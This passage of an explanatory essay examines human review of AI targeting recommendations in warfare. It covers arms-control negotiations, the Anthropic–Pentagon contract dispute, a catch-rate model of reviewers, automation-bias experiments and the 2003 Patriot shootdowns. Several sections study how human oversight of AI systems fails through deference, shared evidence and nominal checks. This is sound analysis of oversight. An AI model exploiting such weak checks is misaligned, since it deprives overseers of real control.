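The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. One provision calls on states to train personnel who "use or approve the use of" military AI, so that they understand the systems' capabilities and limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. That wording covers the analyst and the commander as well as whoever fires the weapon. The declaration is not binding, and this provision addresses only the competence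 test, so a state could comply with it while giving a well-trained analyst ten seconds to decide.

The dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic raised the question of whether a supplier could set such rules by contract. Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly part of Maven. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the company had insisted on contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon replied that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes", and designated the company a supply chain risk. By September 2026 the two sides were in court, and a senior official said Maven had switched to other models months earlier.

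Both positions leave much the same gap in the rules on human approval. A ban on fully autonomous weapons still allows a model to rank targets for a person to approve, however briefly that person looks at them. The "all lawful purposes" position relies on a body of law that does not require individual approval, and on a directive that permits autonomous weapons after review and that the Pentagon can rewrite.

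### The negotiations in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, and they assigned the drafting to a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*, stated that lawful use of these weapons requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

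Most of the measures under that heading set limits in advance. States should restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks the weapon can carry out by itself. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, and make sure people can deactivate it in time. These measures make sense when nobody checks each target, but they are less useful to an analyst with a list of recommendations, who needs evidence about this bus and enough time to examine it.

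The draft also addressed automation bias. Under the provisional text of May 2025, according to Kahn and colleagues, states were to take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" it as much as possible. By December the wording had become "prevent and mitigate". This removed the reference to detection, which requires a military to measure how its operators behave, although "prevent" sounds stronger. The provision was also in a list of measures that states "should" take in addition to their legal obligations. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked delegates to delete the phrase that separated the list from those obligations.

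The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after disputes over a few words. During the drafting, the United States had objected to combining judgment and control into one standard, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It argued that existing law contains no such requirement, that states interpret the terms differently, and that the group should spell out what the law already requires. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control", but the report uses "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

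States agreed on the wording without settling what it meant, so a military could endorse the phrase and still give its reviewers almost no time. Turkey said, in another United Nations transcript, that the wording creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control. Russia accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law but wanted each state to choose the form of that control, according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late deletions and changes, some of them fundamental.

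It is also uncertain whether the report covers decision support. It describes an autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Software that can only send recommendations to a person seems to fall outside that description. But in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that the experts dropped an earlier requirement that the components be "functionally integrated". He argues that the looser wording could include a network in which a sensor collects data, a program analyses it and the output feeds a weapon.

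The definition also depends on what the combination is capable of doing. On Sari's literal reading, equipment that could contribute to an autonomous attack might count as part of a weapon system and need a legal review. A targeting program might then count even while people approve its recommendations, if the same network could also attack without human approval. The group's chair told delegates that the new wording meant the same as the old, and a state could cite this to argue that its targeting software falls outside the definition.

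The review conference that received the report ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

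Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might do little to regulate AI systems that recommend targets to a human analyst. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) thought states could reasonably add these decision support systems to the existing talks, start a separate process for them or take no specific approach. They recommended that states consider whether a separate process is needed.

### Blame without control

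All these texts treat human involvement as a safeguard, but it can also protect the system from criticism. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, compares a human operator with limited control to a car's crumple zone. The crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

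One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Many early accounts blamed the operators, who did not realise that a valve was stuck open. But the light on their panel showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, and they took it to mean the valve was shut. The analyst who sees "troop transport" without the date of the footage is in a similar position. An inquiry could report that a trained human approved the strike on the bus without asking who designed the screen.

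Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, extends the criticism to the rules themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they depend on people doing things they generally do badly, according to the research he reviewed. He argues that such policies also do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. Green's evidence comes from civilian government, where the people subject to a decision can sometimes appeal, so he doesn't show that military review fails as often. His point that oversight makes algorithms easier to adopt applies more readily to the military, because a government that deploys targeting software can answer most public objections by saying that a person always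 decides.

Defenders of the current system reply that responsibility stays with commanders, whatever software their staff use. The UN experts' December draft likewise states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Commanders choose the system, the staffing and the pace, and have a duty to prevent and punish their subordinates' crimes. On this view, blaming only the analyst misuses the law, and the remedy is to apply it to the people higher up.

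That is right about where responsibility ought to lie, but it can be hard to enforce. Commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. But an analyst who honestly believed that the bus still carried troops has probably committed no war crime, since war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness. If so, the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for. The state remains responsible for any breach of the law by its forces. It can also discipline officers for negligence, but only if it is willing to, and the United States was unwilling after the Vincennes shootdown.

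Blame may therefore fall on the analyst, as Elish fears, or on nobody, because everyone involved can point to an honest human mistake. Green proposes that an agency relying on human oversight should have to show evidence, before it adopts the system, that people can provide that oversight.

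## How much a reviewer can improve on the machine

If a military had to show that its reviewers provide real oversight, as Green proposes, it would need to measure the share of wrong recommendations they reject (the catch rate) and the share of correct recommendations they reject (the false rejection rate). A recommendation is wrong if the target should not be attacked, whether because the software misidentified it or because the facts have changed since.

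### From two rates to a share of correct strikes

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the catch rate and r the false rejection rate. A fraction (1 − e)(1 − r) of all recommendations are correct and get approved, and a fraction e(1 − c) are wrong and get approved. The share of approved targets that are correct is therefore:

(1 − e)(1 − r) / [(1 − e)(1 − r) + e(1 − c)]

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 10% are wrong (e = 0.10). An analyst rejects half of the wrong ones (c = 0.50) and 5% of the correct ones (r = 0.05). These inputs, like those in the later calculations, are hypothetical. The analyst rejects 50 of the 100 wrong targets and 45 of the 900 correct ones. Of the 905 targets approved, 855 are correct, or about 94.5%, compared with 90% without review.

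The result is easier to explain with odds. Before review, there are nine correct targets for each wrong one. Review multiplies those odds by (1 − r)/(1 − c), which is 1.9 here, so they rise to about 17 to one. If c equals r, the multiplier is 1 and the share of correct targets stays at 90%, however many targets the analyst rejects. An analyst who tossed a coin for each target would reject about 500, and about 90% of the approved targets would still be correct.

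The coin would still halve the number of wrongful strikes, but only by halving the total number of strikes, which a commander could do by ordering fewer attacks. If the commander still wanted 1,000 strikes, staff would replace the rejected targets with new recommendations, and the coin-tosser would approve about 100 wrong targets, as many as with no review. The analyst with the 50% catch rate would approve about 55.

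That gain can disappear if developers accept weaker matches because they expect a person to check them. With the same analyst, a rise in wrong recommendations from 10% to just over 17% would return the approved list to 90% correct.

### What a rejection rate leaves out

Even an accurate report that a military's analysts reject 30% of AI recommendations is not enough to establish that they improve on the machine. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an example in which an AI system is right 70% of the time and a person follows 70% of its recommendations. The final decisions are all correct if the person rejects exactly the wrong recommendations, but only 40% are correct if every rejected recommendation was right.

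Calibrated reliance, often called appropriate reliance, means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It requires both a high catch rate and a low false rejection rate. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured it, 20 of them with novices. They warn that researchers can't measure it by asking users how much they trust a system or by counting how often users agree with it. An analyst who habitually agrees with a good system will have an excellent record until the system makes a mistake.

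Reviewers can go wrong by accepting too many recommendations, or by accepting about the right number but the wrong ones. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separated these two effects in an earlier experiment, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected that participants relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed, but found that this accounted for little of the loss in performance, most of which came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Telling such people to be more sceptical would probably raise both their catch rate and their false rejection rate, and they would still need a better way to tell good advice from bad.

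A catch rate can also mislead when reported without the false rejection rate. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models review restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The models caught nearly all the errors. But one model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the recommendations came with more detailed accounts of the checks behind them. The reviewers were machines, so the experiment isn't evidence about human analysts. Still, if a military tested its analysts only on wrong targets, an analyst who rejected nearly everything could score very well.

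### The price of a refused target

More accurate software makes review harder to justify. Suppose the analyst is the same but only 1% of recommendations are wrong (e = 0.01). Per 1,000 recommendations, the analyst stops 5 of the 10 wrong strikes and refuses about 50 of the 990 valid ones. The correct share of approved targets rises from 99% to about 99.5%, and the analyst refuses roughly ten valid targets for each wrongful strike prevented.

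Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrongful strike is compared with the loss of a valid one. Call that ratio w, the weight on civilian harm. For each recommendation, review prevents harm worth e × c × w on average and loses valid strikes worth (1 − e) × r. Leaving aside the cost of the analyst's time, review is worthwhile if:

w > (1 − e)r / (e × c)

If 1% of recommendations are wrong, the threshold is 0.0495 / 0.005, or 9.9. By this calculation, a commander who considers a wrongful strike ten times as bad as a lost valid one should keep the analyst, but only barely, and one who considers it five times as bad should approve every recommendation. If 10% are wrong, the threshold falls to 0.9.

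The table gives the minimum weight for an analyst who catches half of the wrong recommendations. All inputs are illustrative.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Minimum weight if r = 5% | Minimum weight if r = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | 99.9 | 20.0 |

Cutting false rejections from 5% to 1% reduces the required weight to a fifth, while raising the catch rate from 50% to 100% would only halve it. So when the software is already accurate, a military may gain more from helping analysts confirm valid targets than from urging them to look harder for mistakes.

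There is also an upper limit. In the case where 1% of recommendations are wrong, the analyst approves about 188 valid targets for each wrong one. Someone who thinks a wrongful strike is more than 188 times as bad as missing a valid target should oppose all of these strikes on this evidence, whether or not an analyst reviews them.

A single weight is also crude, because some false rejections do far more harm than others. If the analyst refuses a real rocket launcher and it fires on a town the next morning, the refusal may lead to more deaths than many mistaken strikes would. An ammunition depot will probably still be there after a second drone pass, so refusing it may only delay the strike by a day. Many false rejections are likely to be of this less harmful kind, which raises w and favours review. Guo and colleagues recommend measuring errors by their consequences instead of simply counting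 them, which would account for these differences. The weight is useful for judging a review procedure, but it doesn't override the law in a particular case, so an analyst who believes that a target is probably a civilian can't approve the strike, even if the procedure gives good results on average.

The calculation also assumes that the catch rate stays the same as the software improves, which is probably too generous. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked 801 untrained volunteers whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Most of the pairs were of different people whom commercial face-recognition software had wrongly matched. The volunteers caught about 91% of the false matches from the software's most lenient setting, but only 79% of those from the strictest. They didn't see the software's verdict, so deference can't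 explain the drop. The stricter setting had removed the easy mistakes and left pairs of people who look alike.

The volunteers also rejected about a third of the true matches. Reviewers may reject a smaller share in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the true matches that the software had scored lowest, and nine of the twelve pairs each volunteer saw were of different people. Stricter software was still safer overall. It made roughly a hundredth as many false matches, and the share of them that volunteers missed was only about two and a half times as large. But the volunteers' results differed between four programs of similar accuracy, so a buyer who compares only the software's error rates could choose the program whose mistakes are hardest for people to see.

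In real use, reviewers see the recommendation, and the system's accuracy may make them less careful. Kahn and colleagues, who tested West Point cadets on identifying targets, cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

### Errors that neither can see

Suppose an old database entry lists a clinic as a barracks. The software recommends the building as a target, and the analyst checks the recommendation against the same entry. The clinic looks like a correct target, so the analyst will reject it about as often as a correct one, at the rate r. The outdated data behind the Minab strike may have had this effect.

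If a share s of the wrong recommendations are invisible in this way, the overall catch rate c is (1 − s) times the catch rate for visible errors, plus s × r. In the first example, 10% of recommendations were wrong. If 40% of those errors are invisible and the analyst still catches half of the visible ones, the overall catch rate falls to 32%, and the share of approved targets that are correct falls from 94.5% to 92.6%. Even an analyst who caught every visible error could raise that share only to 95.7%. If all the errors were invisible, c would equal r and review would leave the share at 90%.

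Trainers could easily overlook this. If they test analysts by planting mistakes that the available data can expose, they will measure the 50%, not the 32%.

Relying on the same evidence as the software can also make an analyst too confident. Suppose an analyst first thinks a building has a 50% chance of being a barracks, and an intercepted message then raises the odds to four to one, or 80%. The software has processed the same message and recommends the building. If it used nothing else, its recommendation adds no information. But an analyst who treats it as separate confirmation will multiply the odds by four again and reach sixteen to one, or 94%.

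In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this mistake correlation neglect and model its consequences mathematically. When the person and the AI share a moderate amount of evidence, advice from a weak AI system can leave the person worse off than no advice. When they share most of it, the best choice is for either the person or the AI to decide alone. Better software doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap, which depends mainly on the sources each can reach. These results are theoretical and assume that people ignore the overlap completely, which a trained analyst might not.

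Making software err differently from people is not easy either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that human and language-model errors were positively correlated in forecasting and social-science tasks. The researchers tried prompts that told the model to correct for human mistakes, argue the opposite view or use other information. Only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task reversed the correlation.

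### Experiments on people and AI together

The best-known summary of how human-AI pairs perform is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a target reviewer does. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average results divided by the spread of individual results. The pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On tasks where people chose between fixed options, the gap with the better of the two was g = −0.27.

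Whether a person improved on the AI depended most on which of them was better at the task alone. When people were better, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people scored 55%, and the pair scored 69%. The AI also scored 73% at identifying birds, but people scored 81% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

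Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search the newer literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this comparison was exploratory and doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

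These results count against expecting review to improve every measure of performance, but they don't show that it fails to prevent wrongful strikes. Most such experiments score performance without giving extra weight to errors that kill civilians. In the illustrative case where 1% of recommendations are wrong, approving everything gives the right decision 99% of the time. The analyst is right only about 94.6% of the time, because they refuse about 50 valid targets. The analyst therefore lowers overall accuracy while halving the number of wrongful strikes.

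Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, report something closer to a catch rate. They gave 416 people 3,957 questions about overseeing AI, such as whether a planned action was unsafe. Committees of three answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and the AI model Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. On 12.7% of the questions the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%. The researchers tried 260 set-ups for choosing between the human and AI answers. On average, the best method in each set-up scored 0.3 percentage points lower than the better source alone.

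People corrected the model less often when they saw its candidate answers. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the committees' accuracy was 36.7% without those answers and 20.6% with them, while on questions that Sonnet got right, it was 7.3 points higher with them. This was not a controlled comparison, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed. A second AI model would have been a weaker check than unaided people, because the two models the researchers compared tended to fail on the same questions more than people and models did.

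## Why people accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones

In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, committees that could see an AI model's answer corrected its mistakes less often than committees that could not. Psychologists have studied this kind of deference since the early 1990s, at first mainly in pilots. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) described it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people stop looking for evidence because the machine has already given them an answer.

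This can lead to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on wrong automated advice, such as approving a strike on a farm truck that the software labelled a launcher. An error of omission is missing something because the automation did not flag it. An analyst might overlook a clinic next to the target because no warning about protected buildings appeared, or a real launcher because the software drew no box around it. The catch rate does not count the missed launcher because there was no recommendation to reject.

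### How advice takes the place of checking

An analyst has to identify an unlabeled truck from its wheels, its shadow and the yard around it. Once the AI has labeled the truck, checking those details is extra work that usually changes nothing. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues wrote that "most people will take the road of least cognitive effort," as quoted in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

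The analyst's attention then moves to the next image or to the radio. Jon McNeill's attention drifted in the same way when he tested Autopilot in 2016 as Tesla's president, a few weeks before the first fatal American crash involving it. Kahn and colleagues quote his email, in which he praised the system and admitted driving past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

In a 2010 model centred on attention, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey propose that people are more likely to stop monitoring a system when it is consistently reliable, when other tasks compete for their attention, and when they are inclined to trust machines. The habit grows stronger while they notice no failures and weakens when they notice one. Citing the same work, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) report in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that automation bias tends to be stronger when an aid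 recommends a specific action than when it only supports analysis. Software that proposes a strike may therefore invite more deference than software that only highlights a vehicle.

Evidence against the AI's label may be on the screen the whole time. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between people who never consult this evidence (weak automation bias) and people who consult it but follow the machine anyway (strong automation bias). A sharper image might help an analyst who could be persuaded to look, but it would do little for one who has already seen hay bales on the truck and decided that the software must be right.

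An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, suggests that some people discount what they have seen when an AI's advice conflicts with it. Participants looked at a stranger's record and then decided whether to cooperate with that person. Among those who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

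Professionals judging cases in their own field deferred less. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own judgment for the AI's conflicting one. Switching improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38 as strong automation bias. But an unsure pathologist who defers to a generally good system may be acting sensibly, even if the result is sometimes worse, and the experiment did not control for confidence. Switching did harm more often than good, which is stronger evidence of bias, but chance could easily produce a split of 38 to 29.

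People also tend to put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka argued that people treat a computer as a teammate and feel less responsible for the result.

A reviewer can also defer to software without trusting it. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools could predict behaviour well, but preferred to use them because they reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. An analyst who approves a recommendation can point to the software if the strike goes wrong, while one who rejects it has to defend the refusal alone, as Petrov did. A course on automation bias would not change that incentive. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly think the word "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people err and lead organisations to choose training when the cause lies elsewhere.

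### Experiments in the cockpit

In *Electronic Checklists* (1992), Mosier, Palmer and Degani tested pilots in a flight simulator. In the best-known result, an automated checklist advised them to shut down an engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. With the automated checklist, 75% shut the engine down, compared with 25% with a traditional one. The situation was evidently confusing even without automation, so the difference of 50 percentage points measures the checklist's effect better than the 75% does. Jovchevski and colleagues report the 75% as a share of pilots, but Aviation Today reports it as a share of crews. If the researchers counted crews, the exact size of the gap is uncertain, because simulator studies with whole crews tend to be small.

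In later simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the researchers reminded pilots beforehand that they could check five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all of them still shut down an engine after a single false message. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots wrote that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. If a military asked its analysts whether they check recommendations before approving them, their answers might also differ from what they do.

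In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the first direct comparison of the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always accurate, so the students could find the right answer on the screen every time.

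Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because the aid was usually right and helped them when it was. Whether the aid was a success depends on how much the missed events matter, which total accuracy doesn't measure. Judging a targeting aid likewise depends on how much wrongful strikes matter.

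Excessive faith in the aid can't fully explain these errors. The students underestimated its reliability, guessing on average that it had announced 81% of events when it had announced 94%. Most still followed it when the gauges showed that it was wrong.

Responsibility seems to have played a part. Students who felt that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But they reported this feeling after the task, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight. In a follow-up with 144 students, adding a second person reduced neither kind of error. That is discouraging for a targeting process in which an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all handle the same recommendation. But the second student also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do, so the pairs did not have two people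 watching full time.

The participants were students earning course credit, and the joystick took up much of their attention. Analysts have more training and far more at stake, but experience doesn't reliably protect people. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The least experienced radiologists were the most likely to follow the AI, whereas Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

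### Why rare errors are harder to catch

More accurate software gives a reviewer less reason to check its recommendations. Suppose a full check takes two minutes and always exposes a wrong recommendation. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, an analyst who checks everything finds a mistake about every 20 minutes. If 0.1% are wrong, finding one takes more than 33 hours. An analyst who skips the checks will be right 99.9% of the time and will probably hear no complaints. That may be a sensible use of the analyst's time, but it endangers the people whose house the software wrongly recommends as a target.

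Consistently reliable software also makes people less watchful, but greater accuracy can still make it safer overall. In a hypothetical case, if the share of wrong recommendations falls from 10% to 1% and the share of those errors that reviewers catch falls from 50% to 20%, the number of wrong targets approved per 1,000 recommendations drops from 50 to 8. The loss of vigilance matters most to a military that judged the software safe enough by assuming reviewers would keep catching half of its errors.

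How much people check also depends on how hard checking is. Researchers first saw automation bias as a problem of divided attention, but a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found it even when people had a single task, such as looking for cancer on scans or interpreting heart traces. They drew attention to the difficulty of checking the advice, which they call verification complexity. In an experiment, Lyell and colleagues gave 120 final-year medical students a simulated prescribing system. In simple cases, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked at less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

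Some targets are much easier to verify than others. An analyst with a sharp image can check a "launcher" label by looking at the vehicle. To check a score that marks a man as a suspected fighter because of his phone contacts and movements, the analyst may have to reconstruct weeks of his life from several databases. Reviewers will probably catch fewer mistakes in scores like this, even if they check them just as carefully.

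### Algorithm aversion

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described the opposite tendency in 2015. Participants in their experiments could have their bonus depend on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person, often themselves. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made similar mistakes.

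In a 2018 follow-up, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Being able to override software may therefore make reviewers more comfortable relying on it, whether or not they override it well.

The findings on automation bias and algorithm aversion are compatible, partly because the experiments put people in different positions. Dietvorst's participants saw how the forecasts turned out and then had time to choose whom to rely on. Skitka's students were busy and had to respond to each instruction as it came. A gauge they missed in the red zone went back to normal after ten seconds, so they might never learn the aid had failed.

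The same analyst can accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones, because trust depends on which errors come to light. Errors the analyst misses do not damage trust, but one that the analyst catches, or that becomes a scandal, can damage it badly. High expectations probably make the disappointment worse. In a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues, most participants initially expected an automated aid to perform much better than a human one.

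Reviewers of targets get poor feedback on both their approvals and their rejections. Staff may record a strike on the wrong house as a success, and nobody can observe what would have happened if a reviewer had approved a target they rejected. An analyst's trust in the software may therefore depend more on which of its errors are discovered than on how many it makes.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

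During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A senior investigator later told John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, that his 1992 paper on the risks of automated air defence had predicted everything that happened. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also flew and misidentification was much more likely.

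The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March when a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight towards them. According to Britain's Ministry of Defence, the crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, so they fired. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed, that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that the rules of engagement were not robust enough. FlightGlobal reported that the operators were newly trained and that vital parts of the battery's communications system were still on their way to the Gulf.

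The check the crew made therefore could not reliably distinguish a missile from a friendly aircraft with faulty equipment. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the identification system had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. The lack of a reply was weak evidence of an enemy, but the crew believed that they had little time and that a missile was about to hit them. They may have trusted the label too much. They also had nobody nearby with better information to ask.

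After that shootdown, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready. Less than two weeks later, electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and its missile searched for the nonexistent target and hit the F/A-18 instead.

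The second shootdown is a poor example of automation bias, though several writers cite both shootdowns as examples. The director seems to have believed the false track but, by Hawley's account, did not mean to approve an attack. The human check failed because the director misunderstood which action would count as approval. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley considered unfair hindsight.

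Mistakes were likely because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software had misjudged one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or about 18%, hit friendly aircraft. But the system probably stopped all nine missiles. A crew that hesitated over every alarm could have let one through, and commanders had feared that some might carry chemical warheads.

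Army doctrine and training encouraged Patriot crews to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues report that official guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and they quote criticism of a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Training relied on rote drills. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War added to this confidence, and after that war the Army reduced its crews' experience and training. Operators had to stay alert through what Major General Michael Vane called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

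After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule largely put Patriot out of use. Within weeks, the military had gone from trusting the system too much to hardly letting it operate. This may have been algorithm aversion or reasonable caution, but we can't tell which from the war because no more missiles came. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

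### The Navy's approach with Aegis

The Navy's Aegis has much the same modes as Patriot, including one in which it fires unless a person stops it. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems to show how an organisation can influence reliance on similar technology. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help to identify a radar track, and they can do so by hand even in an automatic mode. Navy training material warns that the identification equipment may be malfunctioning. The Army gave Patriot crews less reason to doubt the machine and fewer people to share the work of checking it.

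But distrust of equipment does not necessarily lead to restraint. Under the same 1991 Navy manual, sailors are to send aircraft to look at a contact that gives no identification reply, but if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A Navy crew that followed this rule might also have fired on the silent Tornado.

The comparison is also too small to establish which approach works better. The Navy's system in the Vincennes shootdown and the Army's in the 2003 shootdowns faced different threats, and a handful of disasters is too few to calculate an error rate for either. The comparison does show that "a human can halt the engagement" can describe very different jobs. Hawley concluded from his experience with Patriot that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice.

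### Loss of skill and generative AI

Reviewers can also lose the ability to judge recommendations themselves. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had "atrophied". The choice of training was as much a cause as the automation.

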